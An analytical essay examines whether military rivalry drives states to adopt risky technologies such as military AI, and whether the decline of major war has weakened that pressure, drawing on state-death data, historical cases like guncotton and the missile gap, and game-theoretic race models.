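# Does military rivalry push states to adopt risky technologies, and does the decline of major war change this?

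## The argument and its terms

International relations scholars have long argued over whether military rivalry pushes states to use powerful technologies before anyone knows how to use them safely. Military AI is the current example. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, told its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its operators intend.

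Seven years earlier Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security, had ranked the same two dangers in the opposite order. In an article that CNAS (2019) summarized, he wrote that the real danger for each country was that everyone would rush to deploy unsafe systems because they believed they were in a race. Scharre and the Pentagon disagree about whether a government should give in to the pressure to hurry, but both accept that the pressure exists. An older dispute is about how strong that pressure is, and whether it has faded now that the most powerful states rarely fight each other.

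### The argument and the reply

The argument that rivalry makes states reckless has four steps.

1. Rivals punish states that fall behind.
2. States therefore adopt useful technology quickly.
3. Quick adoption means accepting dangers that time would reduce.
4. So rivalry produces risky adoption.

The reply adds three more.

5. Major war has become rare.
6. States now pursue wealth first.
7. So the pressure in premise 1 has weakened.

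The punishment in premise 1 can be conquest or something less severe. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion, and that a backward state also loses bargaining power and influence. They quote Joseph Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." The theorist Kenneth Waltz called this an "evolutionary pressure" on states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. No central authority protects states from one another, so they guard their relative power, and AI looks likely to affect that power greatly.

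Premise 2 needs support because new technology threatens existing industries and jobs, and the people who stand to lose lobby against it. One estimate that Milner and Solstad cite attributes half of the observed variation in how technologies spread to such lobbies. They argue that a foreign threat matters because it gives leaders a reason to overrule the opposition. The obstacles they list include prohibitive safety standards as well as trade restrictions and monopolies, so a government under threat might remove a sensible safety rule for the same reason it breaks up a railroad monopoly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the case for AI specifically, arguing that countries that keep relying on humans for defense, economic development or regulation could be at a disadvantage against countries willing to hand more power to AI systems.

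Premise 3 links speed to danger, and it could be true in two ways. First, states may lack experience with a new technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) borrows the idea of a "break-in period" from earlier work on AI and nuclear war. Errors and misunderstandings are most likely just after a new capability arrives and become less likely as people learn, so a state that deploys on the first day faces the highest risk. Second, the design that performs best may also be the most likely to go wrong. For example, President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviets invaded. This made it harder for the Soviets to win by cutting communications, but he knew it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

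Neither mechanism necessarily operates for every technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states without qualification that building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of task) is faster and easier if the builder ignores safety. That may well be right, but it is a claim about one technology, and premise 3 needs separate evidence for each new one.

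The conclusion in premise 4 is a prediction about what states do, and it does not imply that the gamble benefits them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, warned in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that superiority is not the same as security, because deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise disputes the assumption that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure. Even if these critics are right and rivalry pushes states into a bad gamble, premise 4 would still be true.

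In the reply, premises 5 and 6 come most directly from the political scientist John Mueller. In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), he argued that war among developed countries was disappearing, as dueling and slavery had, and that prestige now came mainly from economic success. Steven Pinker later brought the first claim to a much wider audience. Premise 7 comes from the historian Turchin and the economist Robin Hanson. In *Of Course War Is Evil*, Turchin imagines aliens who arrive and stop all wars between states. He expects that, without some peaceful substitute for the competition that used to eliminate dysfunctional states, elites would grow more selfish and states would slowly lose the ability to cooperate internally. Hanson writes in *Our Eight Great Contests* that rising wealth, health and peace have greatly cut the selection pressure on whole cultures. Both worry about decay, and neither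 passage is about dangerous technology. But if they are right that peace weakens the penalty for being badly run, it presumably also weakens the penalty for being technologically cautious.

However, premise 7 of the reply does not follow from premises 5 and 6 unless the old punishment worked mainly through major war or the fear of it. If rivals can also punish a state that falls behind with threats, bad bargains and lost influence, much of premise 1 could still hold without major war. Premise 6 has a similar problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the automation of labor as a possible source of economic competitiveness, so a state that cared only about wealth might still want to race.

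### War and rivalry

A great power is a state with the means to fight any other state in a major war, and a major war is a war with great powers on both sides. Other definitions give different counts. Mueller's "war among developed countries" excludes the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, but the definition used here includes it if China was a great power in 1950. The Strategist's *Is major war obsolete?* reports that the political scientist Jack Levy found 113 interstate wars involving a great power between 1495 and 1975, but only nine wars that drew in almost all the great powers. Such wars were rare long before anyone called them obsolete, so premise 5 means rather little until its defender specifies which wars should have happened but did not.

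A rivalry is a competition in which each state expects that the other might use force or threats against it, whether or not they ever fight. Echevarria (2026), in *Strategic Rivalries*, describes two scholarly definitions. Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz require only that two competing states expect future conflict. William Thompson's stricter definition requires that the states see their relationship as more hostile than cooperative, be capable of challenging each other, and be a source of recurring threats or disputes that could turn military. The United States and China meet both definitions. Some scholars also require actual military clashes, and *Perceptions of Rivalry* describes the question as unsettled. Requiring clashes would be a mistake here because it would rule out rivalry without fighting by definition, and the reply to the argument depends on what happens when rivals stop fighting.

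Rivals also don't have to be great powers. *Closing the Gap Between Threat and Rival* (Echevarria, 2026) names China, Russia and Iran as America's three current rivals, and Iran could not fight a major war as the term is used above. A decline in major war therefore leaves much rivalry in place, including some that turns violent.

The historical record supports keeping the two ideas apart. According to figures that Echevarria collects, rivals accounted for about 77 percent of wars between 1816 and 1999 and about 91 percent of those after 1945, even as wars between great powers declined. These are shares of wars, so they do not mean that rivals fought more often. He also reports that, of 139 rivalries that ended after 1815, 76 de-escalated peacefully, while 48 ended when one side suffered a decisive military defeat or collapsed politically or economically under the strain of a long conflict.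 Roughly one in three therefore ended in something close to ruin for one side, which gives premise 1 some support. The figures do not show how many of the losers lost because their technology was behind.

The Cold War is a difficult case for the reply. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, yet Stafford and colleagues take many of their examples of dangerous behavior from those decades. Pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks. If rivalry without war was enough to make governments accept such risks, the absence of war cannot by itself have removed the pressure. A defender of the reply could answer that both governments constantly prepared for a major war, and that the expectation of one has since faded. This seems a fair answer, but it requires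 measuring expectations, which is much harder than counting wars. Governments can also choose to act as though peace had already ended. The Department of War told its staff to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war," at a time when no great power was fighting another.

People often confuse this question with whether arms races cause wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that arms races do not reliably lead to war, though they are most dangerous inside an existing rivalry. The argument in premises 1 to 4 would hold even if every race ended in a stable standoff, provided that the states involved took serious risks along the way.

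### Speed and risk

Adoption means putting a technology into use, not inventing it or merely testing it. Most countries invent very little of what they use. Milner and Solstad cite estimates that the seven largest industrialized countries made up about 84 percent of the world's research and development spending in 1995, and that foreign technology accounts for around 90 percent or more of productivity growth from technology in most countries. Armed forces can be slow to adopt a technology even when it was invented nearby. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* puts openly available Chinese models three to seven months behind the best American ones, and argues that this lead means almost nothing to militaries that need years to absorb AI.

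A risky technology is one whose early use could cause serious harm to its user, its rivals or third parties. The definition specifies early use because Premise 3 concerns harm that nobody intends and that more time would help to prevent. An artillery shell is not risky in this sense, because it is dangerous when it works as intended, and further testing would make it more dangerous.

It also matters who suffers the harm. A rifle that bursts injures the soldier holding it, so his government has reason to care even without a treaty. Other harms fall first on the rival. Stafford and colleagues give the example of an AI adviser that misreads intelligence, wrongly predicts an attack and recommends striking first. The adopter has less reason to worry about this error, at least until it considers retaliation. Some harms spread to everyone. Criminals have stolen cyberweapons from the US government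 and used them against people around the world, and Danzig expected that pathogens or AI systems released by accident in one country could threaten all the others.

Shared risk is the most troubling of these for the argument, because a state's own caution may not protect it. A state can protect its soldiers from a rifle prone to bursting by refusing to adopt it, but refusing a technology that could cause a worldwide disaster works only if rivals refuse as well. If they go ahead, the state faces the same disaster and also loses the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, presents a formal model of this kind of danger, in which each state trades safety against performance and a disaster would affect all of them. We may learn little about how states handle such a danger from evidence about how armies treat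 weapons that injure their own troops.

Finally, how quickly states adopt a technology is a separate matter from how dangerous it is, as the history of guncotton shows. Guncotton, which is cotton treated with acids, appeared in 1846. As a propellant, it made almost no smoke and left no residue in the barrel, but it burned so violently that it shattered ordinary muskets. By the early 1850s, according to American Rifleman's *The Gun Cotton Cartridge*, every military power except Austria had given up its experiments. As late as 1879, HistoryNet reports, the US Ordnance Department expected guncotton to remain too unstable for military service. Britain did use it in underwater mines and torpedoes from the 1870s. But states adopted it as a propellant slowly or not at all, during decades when they had plenty of reason to want it.

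Five years later a French chemist, Paul Vieille, found that treating guncotton with ether and alcohol turned it into a gel that burned at a manageable rate. By 1886 France had a new rifle built around his powder, Poudre B. Handloader's *Propellant Profiles* describes the other powers catching up soon afterward. Most of them had given up on guncotton as a propellant some three decades earlier, but they quickly adopted this safer form. It was still dangerous, and investigators later blamed decaying Poudre B for the explosion that destroyed the French battleship *Liberté* in 1911.

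The guncotton story is consistent with the argument, because the danger fell on the adopter and a propellant that destroys the guns firing it offers little advantage to anyone who hurries to adopt it. But the story also shows that fast adopters are not necessarily reckless, since states sometimes move quickly because somebody has already solved the safety problem.

### What evidence bears on which premise

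Different premises need different kinds of evidence. Theories and historical records of how states rise and disappear bear on premise 1. Adoption statistics bear on premise 2, though they measure how quickly states adopt a technology and not how dangerous it is. Historical cases are the best source for premise 3, because they can show what officials knew about a risk when they accepted or refused it. Formal models help establish when premise 4 follows from the others, and experiments can check whether people behave as the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports one such experiment, in which participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. For the reply, war statistics bear on premise 5, and data on military budgets and trade bear on premise 6.

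Premise 7 is the hardest to test because nobody can directly measure the pressure on a government. One can instead compare how states behaved in more and less dangerous periods, or look at what they are doing now with a technology that many of their own experts consider unsafe. Military AI is the obvious example.

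## How rivalry could act on states: elimination, imitation and fear

If rivals punish states that fall behind, as premise 1 claims, this could change how states behave in three ways. Rivals might eliminate states that fail to adapt, so that most of the remaining states are ones that adapted. States might copy the winners, which political scientists call emulation. Or leaders might foresee defeat and change course out of fear. These mechanisms are easy to confuse because any of them would leave rivals with similar armies, but they require different conditions.

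Elimination can spread a practice without anyone understanding what is happening, but only if states disappear fairly often and for reasons connected to that practice. Imitation requires a winner to copy and some idea of why it won. Fear requires only a leader who believes that falling behind will harm their state and who can act on that belief.

Kenneth Waltz used elimination, imitation and fear in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism, which explains state behavior mainly by the absence of a world government. He compared states to firms in a market, where competition ruins inefficient firms whatever their owners intend. If some states do relatively well, he wrote, others will "emulate them or fall by the wayside." He argued that fear of the consequences of falling behind leads states to balance against powerful rivals. He also described a milder pressure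 to conform, which he called socialization. For example, the Bolsheviks preached world revolution and flouted diplomatic custom after 1917, but by the Genoa conference of 1922 they behaved much like other diplomats.

Waltz knew that the market analogy fits elimination badly, because states die much less often than firms. He would bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, over large corporations to still exist in a hundred years.

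### How often states die

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal later counted state deaths, which she defines in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. A state can therefore die without its borders changing. Between 1816 and 1945 a state died every three years on average, although the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point.

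On these figures, a typical state had very roughly a 1 in 200 chance of dying in any given year, or 1 in 10 over two decades. Many weapons become obsolete in less than two decades, so war could eliminate only a small share of the states that neglected a new weapon before something else replaced it.

After 1945 even this pressure nearly vanished. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) used event history analysis, which estimates how the risk of an event varies with circumstances, and found that violent state death "virtually ceases after 1945." According to Knowt's student notes on the article, the yearly risk fell to about 6 percent of its earlier level. North Vietnam still took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to absorb Kuwait in 1990.

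Fazal's other results weaken the case for elimination even before 1945. If conquest weeded out states that failed to modernize, weak states should have died more often than strong ones, but she found only a tenuous relationship between power and survival. Location mattered much more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die because each rival feared that the other would seize the territory first. According to Knowt, their risk of violent death was about 2.4 times that of other states. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, despite Polish attempts at internal reform.

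A defender of elimination can fairly object that the 2004 study probably leaves out many of the places where a gap in weapons mattered most. As Knowt describes it, the study counts only states that had at least 500,000 people and met a test of international recognition. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, which Fazal describes as a slight that often preceded invasion. The political scientist Douglas Lemke has since collected data on a wider group that he calls territorial contenders, which includes unrecognized governments such as Somaliland's and rebels who can keep a government out of part of its territory. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, reviewing Lemke's book, reports that defeat raised the risk of death in this larger group. But as with the rivalries that ended in ruin, backward technology need not have been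 the reason for the defeats.

Fazal's *State Death* argues that violent state death almost stopped because of a norm against conquest, a shared standard that states should not take one another's territory by force. Woodrow Wilson promoted the idea after the First World War, and the United States helped write it into the UN Charter after the Second. Fazal gives American backing much of the credit. But the evidence for the norm is weaker outside the rich world. Lemke's *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) studied only developing countries and found that death became less likely after 1945 for territorial contenders but not for sovereign states, even though sovereign states are the ones the norm is supposed to protect.

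Dan Altman disputes the norm more directly. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he assembled new data on attempted conquests and found that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. Before 1945 a conqueror often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area, but today a state is more likely to seize a small area, usually one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and then try to avoid a war over it. This tactic is known as a fait accompli. Because such seizures have not declined, Altman concludes that states are avoiding aggression likely to cause war, and that changing borders by force is not itself taboo. In his view, conquest changed because war declined, rather than the reverse.

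Altman's evidence counts against a norm that protects all territory equally. Fazal could reply that the norm was always strongest against conquering whole states, and on that point their findings agree. This agreement matters more for elimination than the dispute does, because a state that loses an ungarrisoned island keeps its army, ministries and old habits.

Conquest could return. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, describes the norm against conquest as a crumbling pillar of the international order after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, argue that Donald Trump's threats to take territory by force are eroding it further. Fazal expects the states that border great powers to face the highest risk if the norm fails. Conquest of those states would do little to bring back elimination among the great powers, and premise 4 is mostly about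 great powers.

### When the losers survive

Selection can in principle work without eliminating states, because a practice also becomes more common, or at least more important, if the states that use it gain power and the others lose it. In the industrial revolution, for example, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, according to the estimate in Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, and Britain moved from the political margins to a leading military position. Most of the countries it overtook still exist, but they lost influence, which is the milder punishment Milner and Solstad write about.

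Elimination could also mean the fall of a government, which may be a better definition. The Soviet Union installed a new regime in Hungary in 1956 without claiming Hungarian land, and Vietnam did something similar in Cambodia in 1978, though it claimed some disputed islands. Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths even though the borders did not move. Gleditsch asks whether regime change should count as state death more generally. The answer affects Fazal's statistics, but selection depends on whether the new rulers do things differently, and foreign conquerors usually make sure that they do. The country's survival is also little comfort to a leader who expects to lose office or his life.

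Both substitutes have limits as explanations of why states adopt risky technologies. Governments fall for many reasons, including bread prices and lost elections, so a government's fall is weak evidence about its weapons choices. Influence depends heavily on wealth, so selection by influence may favor states with productive industry over states that are quick to buy untested weapons. The Soviet Union had one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals when it broke up in 1991, so its collapse was not a penalty for technological caution.

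Fazal reports that about half of the states that died violently after 1816 later returned, and that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones did. Other weak states survive because they are strong in one area. Assadi points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. Such weapons keep rivals from exploiting almost any other weakness their owner has. They also give other weak states a strong reason to want them, roughly as the argument in premises 1 to 4 would predict.

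There is some direct evidence that governments relax when conquest becomes unlikely. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's work on border fixity, the expectation that borders will not change. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to hold the country's borders. This supports premise 7 and resembles the decay that Turchin predicts. But Zaire was a weak state protected by a general rule, so it is a poor guide to how a great power would act when its rival is building new missiles.

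### Could elimination return in the long run?

Guive Assadi, writing at the Center for the Governance of AI, argues that modern experience may lead us to underrate competition. He describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced, so competition spread a way of life that was probably worse for those who lived it.

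Assadi accepts that modern states seem to have more freedom than this. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, even though nuclear power is generally safer and he thinks the restrictions make these states less competitive. He gives two reasons why this freedom may not last.

People today live far above subsistence, so they can pursue things other than survival. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, growth in income per person must eventually stop. Population growth might then push incomes back down to subsistence, and societies could no longer keep up practices that put them at a disadvantage.

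The other concerns the speed of technological change. When technology changes quickly, no set of institutions has time to displace its competitors before conditions change and a different set has the advantage. If technology eventually stabilizes, there will be enough time for selection to work.

The best objection is that both reasons apply to a world in which growth or technological change has slowed a great deal, not to the present. Assadi's point about speed implies that elimination should be weak now, since technology is changing fast. He can be right about the distant future while premise 7 is right about this century. He also describes developments that might end the competition before any slowdown, including a world government, strong cooperation among states, a lasting advantage for defense over attack, and AI systems that preserve the goals of the people who set them up. His argument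 is a good reason not to assume that today's slack is permanent, but it gives no reason to think that states currently face a serious risk of elimination if they wait for a technology to become safe.

### Copying the winner

Emulation can work much faster than elimination because the losers do not have to disappear. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, armies across Europe and beyond copied Prussia's general staff and its system of conscription and reserves. Most of the states that copied Prussia had not lost to it but learned from the defeats of states that had.

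However, emulation explains quick adoption better than reckless adoption, because states copy what has already worked for another state. The first state to use a new weapon takes the risk, and those that follow can see how it turned out. For example, the other powers adopted smokeless powder after France had shown that it worked. If emulation were the only pressure on states, most would wait for another state to try a new weapon first.

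Imitation could still spread danger in two ways. First, a technology that works well for years and then fails catastrophically will look like a success to everyone who copies it before the failure. Second, a state may copy a weapon without getting the winner's results. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) gives the example of the machine gun, which helped attackers when only one side had it. Once both sides had machine guns and barbed wire, the result was the trench stalemate of the First World War.

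The decline of major war presumably weakens imitation somewhat, because wars between strong armies are the most convincing test of a weapon and few are now fought. States can still learn from smaller wars, exercises and each other's publicity, though these sources are easier to misread.

### Fear, and the gaps that did not exist

Of the three, only fear gives a state a reason to adopt a technology before anyone knows whether it works. It also depends least on war. A leader who thinks war is unlikely may still do a great deal to avoid losing one, because the loss would be so bad. If deterrence keeps the peace, the long absence of war may even persuade leaders that they must always stay prepared. In the formal race models discussed later, each side likewise reacts to what its rival might achieve.

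Fast technological change weakens elimination but probably strengthens fear. A state that is two years behind has more to worry about when weapons change quickly than when they barely change from one decade to the next.

But fear depends on what leaders believe about a rival, and they can be badly wrong. In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new Bison bombers over Moscow at an air show, apparently sending the same planes past more than once to make the fleet look bigger. American intelligence later projected as many as 800 Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960, but the actual number was below 200. By the time U-2 spy planes began to undermine the estimate, Congress had voted the US Air Force more money for bombers than President Eisenhower had requested.

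The missile gap followed the same pattern. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. In September 1961, US intelligence used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large a nuclear arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

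These episodes show that fear can drive a large military program even when there is no war and the state is not actually behind its rival. They also make premise 7 harder to defend, because leaders may go on expecting a major war after it has become unlikely. Conversely, a government that underestimates its rival will feel no pressure even if the threat is real.

Rivals have trouble correcting each other's mistakes. Assadi notes that the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing something that would help an enemy destroy them. Some leaders also want their rivals to be mistaken. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles because he wanted Americans to think he had more of them than he did.

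Instead of buying the new weapon, a frightened government can look for allies, as Waltz expected, or negotiate limits, or spend the money on protecting what it already has. Fear makes waiting seem more dangerous, but whether leaders accept an unsafe technology depends on how they compare that danger with the risk of an accident.

### Resistance inside the state

A state's response to a threat has to come from its armed services, ministries and manufacturers, and many of them have something to lose. The account so far leaves this out by treating the state as one person. A navy run by battleship officers may not want a weapon that makes battleships obsolete, and the shipyards that build battleships may not want it either.

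Horowitz's adoption capacity theory is meant to explain when this resistance succeeds. It holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial cost and the organizational difficulty of adopting it. The financial cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. The organizational difficulty depends on how much the innovation disrupts what a military sees as its central task, or the status of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force. A cheap innovation that fits existing habits should spread quickly. An expensive one should stay limited to rich states, and a disruptive one may stall even in a state that can easily afford it.

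Horowitz's example of disruption is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. That navy was also the world's best at using battleships, and it at first saw carriers mainly as a way to provide spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz argues that leading militaries often struggle with this kind of change because it is hard to persuade an organization to remake itself when it thinks it is winning. If so, rivalry may push hardest on challengers, and the strongest states may be the slowest to respond.

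This is a serious problem for premise 2 but a smaller one for premise 3 than it might seem. Officers usually resist a weapon because it threatens their careers or their idea of what the service is for, not because it is unsafe. A dangerous technology that suits the existing elite would meet little of this resistance, and the service might well campaign for it. During the missile gap debate, the US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, consistently produced higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy did.

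## Formal models of races for dangerous technology

Modelers use game theory to work out when the danger of falling behind outweighs the danger of an accident. They specify what each side can do and how much it values each outcome, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side would do better by changing only its own. Such a model can show what else must be true for premise 4 to follow from the earlier premises, but it cannot prove that rivalry ever made a real government reckless.

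### The size of the prize

The simplest useful model, from Hoffman's *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), leaves out the dangers of the technology itself. Hoffman wanted to explain why Europeans dominated gunpowder weapons by the 1700s, although the technology came from China and armies across Eurasia had used it expertly. He thinks competition, the usual explanation among historians, cannot alone explain why Europeans pushed the technology further than anyone else, so he looks at what rulers stood to win and what it cost them to compete.

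In his model, two rulers compete for a prize worth P. Entering the contest costs each of them a fixed amount b. A ruler who enters then chooses how much effort to make, at a cost of c per unit, and his chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. If the efforts are z₁ and z₂, the first ruler expects

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c × z₁ − b.

A little more effort raises the first ruler's chance of winning at the rate z₂/(z₁ + z₂)², where z₁ is his effort and z₂ is his rival's. He adds effort until the expected gain from another unit, P × z₂/(z₁ + z₂)², equals its cost, c. Identical rulers choose the same effort z, so P/(4z) = c and z = P/(4c). Each spends P/4 on effort, wins half the time, and expects a net gain of P/2 − P/4 − b, where P is the prize and b is the fixed cost of entering. Both will enter the contest only if this is at least zero, which requires P ≥ 4b.

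The condition is harder to meet for a ruler who pays more per unit of effort than his rival. If his costs are twice his rival's, he will compete only if the prize is at least 9b. Hoffman uses such political and military conditions to explain why the rest of Eurasia, including Qing China and Tokugawa Japan, had less reason to improve its guns. He also assumes that rulers learned by doing, so more effort improved weapons faster.

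When b and c are both 1, each ruler puts in four units of effort for a prize of 16, two for a prize of 8, and one for a prize of 4. Effort falls in proportion to the prize until the prize drops below 4. Then at most one ruler competes, and he can take the prize unopposed. This is roughly what premise 7 predicts if states have less to gain from beating each other than they once did.

But peace could also come from a rise in the fixed cost of competing, b. Since each ruler's effort, P/(4c), does not depend on b, two rulers facing a higher b would try as hard as before until one of them dropped out. The basic model also does not describe states that stay heavily armed without fighting. Hoffman points to an extended version of the model for the armed peace in Europe after 1815.

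Daudin (2016), reviewing Hoffman's later book, doubts that violent and glory-hungry elites carefully weighed the costs and benefits of war. He adds that, in Hoffman's own narrative, the value of the prize was subjective. This makes the model harder to apply to the present, because a prize made partly of glory could stay large after land and plunder had lost their value.

### Adding a shared danger

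In Hoffman's model, rulers can waste money, but their weapons never cause a disaster. To add this risk, suppose two equally matched states are racing to deploy a new technology, and each can go carefully or fast. The numbers here are illustrative. Winning has a payoff of 1 and losing has a payoff of −e, where e stands for enmity. Going fast against a careful rival raises a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. It also adds 0.1 to the chance of a disaster, which would reduce each state's payoff by D, whoever wins.

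The extra 0.3 chance of winning raises a state's expected payoff by 0.3 × (1 + e), because a state that wins gains 1 and avoids losing e. The extra risk lowers that payoff by 0.1 × D. A state therefore goes fast if D is below 3(1 + e), which is 3 when e is 0 and 6 when e is 1.

What if the rival is already going fast? A careful state then has only a 0.2 chance of winning, and going fast restores it to 0.5. The gain is again 0.3 and the added risk is again 0.1, so the threshold is the same. Below it, a state goes fast whatever it expects its rival to do. With e at 1 and D at 5, a state can expect these payoffs:

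| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 0 | −1.1 |
| State goes fast | 0.1 | −1 |

Both states go fast and get −1, although each could have had 0 if both had been careful. Their odds of winning are still even, but together they have created a 20 percent chance of disaster. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and premise 4 is true in this example.

This no longer holds if speed matters less. If going fast raises the chance of winning only to 0.6, the threshold falls to 1 + e, or 2 when e is 1, and two states facing a disaster that costs 5 would both be careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar model, in which a frontrunner and a laggard choose between a race and a moratorium on superintelligence, and technological uncertainty reduces the advantage of speed. By its formulas, racing against an evenly matched rival that pauses raises a state's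 chance of winning to about 82 percent when the uncertainty parameter is 0.1, but only to about 57 percent when it is 0.5.

This example also partly supports the reply to the argument. If a long peace reduces e from 1 to 0, the threshold drops from 6 to 3, and states refuse some risks they would once have taken. The threshold stays above zero because even a state that does not fear its rival gains something by winning. How much it gains depends partly on whether the technology also makes its owner rich.

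The example assumes that the two states' risks add up, so a state always makes disaster less likely by being careful. If instead the chance of disaster is 0.1 once either state goes fast, and no higher if both do, a state facing a fast rival gains no safety from caution and goes fast however large D is. If D is above the earlier threshold, there are then two equilibria, one in which both states are careful and one in which both go fast, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other.

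*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result for a race to build artificial general intelligence. In its model, the catastrophe is global and nearly all the benefits go to the winner. A worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which states deploy early despite expecting a net loss after accounting for the risk. Which assumption is better depends on the technology. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens each add to the chance of a leak, so restraint by one country helps. A technology that would be catastrophic the first time anyone built it is closer to the 2025 paper's model.

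### What rivals know about each other

The example also assumes that both states know they are evenly matched. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examine what happens when they don't know this. They also let each state choose any level of safety s between 0 and 1, instead of only careful or fast. A state with research capability x has a performance of x − s in the race, so each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit.

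The chance that state i beats state j is exp(m kᵢ) / [exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ)], where k is performance and m is decisiveness. When m is 0, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever its performance. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 10, and 99 percent when m is 50.

The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s. If it works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η is the enmity between the states. Otherwise, a disaster leaves both with 0. When η is at its maximum of 1, a state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

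Emery-Xu, Park and Trager solve this game under three conditions. In the no-information case, a state does not know even its own capability, so it cannot tell whether cutting corners would help and is reluctant to try. This case is always at least as safe as the private case, in which each state knows only its own capability. In the private case, capable states expect to win and so can give up some performance for safety, while weak ones cut corners. In the public case, both capabilities are known, and the outcome depends on the gap between them.

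In the public case, when decisiveness is infinite, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity (η), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 or more takes no risk. A lead of 0.45 produces a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 produces a 90 percent chance.

Revealing capabilities can therefore raise or lower the risk. States that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to cut corners, because neither expects the laggard to catch up. States that discover they are close lower their safety standards to get ahead. In a simulated race with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy while m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. This is because states in a close, open race quickly become more careful as decisiveness falls, since each can see that it would gain much less by cutting corners. A weak state that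 cannot see its rival's capabilities adjusts more slowly.

The history of the atomic bomb has been cited as evidence for the role of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible. Secrecy and spending rose, and the project took 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944. This sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the Second World War in December 1941, which could explain most of it.

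The paper also matches one historical case to each combination of a small or large gap with private or public information. These cases illustrate the model but are too few to test it. The missile gap is the example of a large gap with private information, though building a thousand missiles is not quite the same as deploying an unsafe design. The space race represents a small gap with public information. South Africa's secret nuclear program represents a small gap with private information, which is an odd choice because South Africa was far behind the superpowers in nuclear technology.

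States choose less safety in two extensions of the model. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, each state benefits less from its own caution and so invests less in it. And if autocracies care less about disasters than democracies do, a democracy will choose less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

### Enmity and the laggard's gamble

As enmity rises, states choose either the same level of safety or a lower one under all three conditions. In the worked example, enmity (e) appears only in the benefit of going fast, so a state that hates its rival more has a stronger reason to win but no additional reason to avoid a disaster that would hurt both equally.

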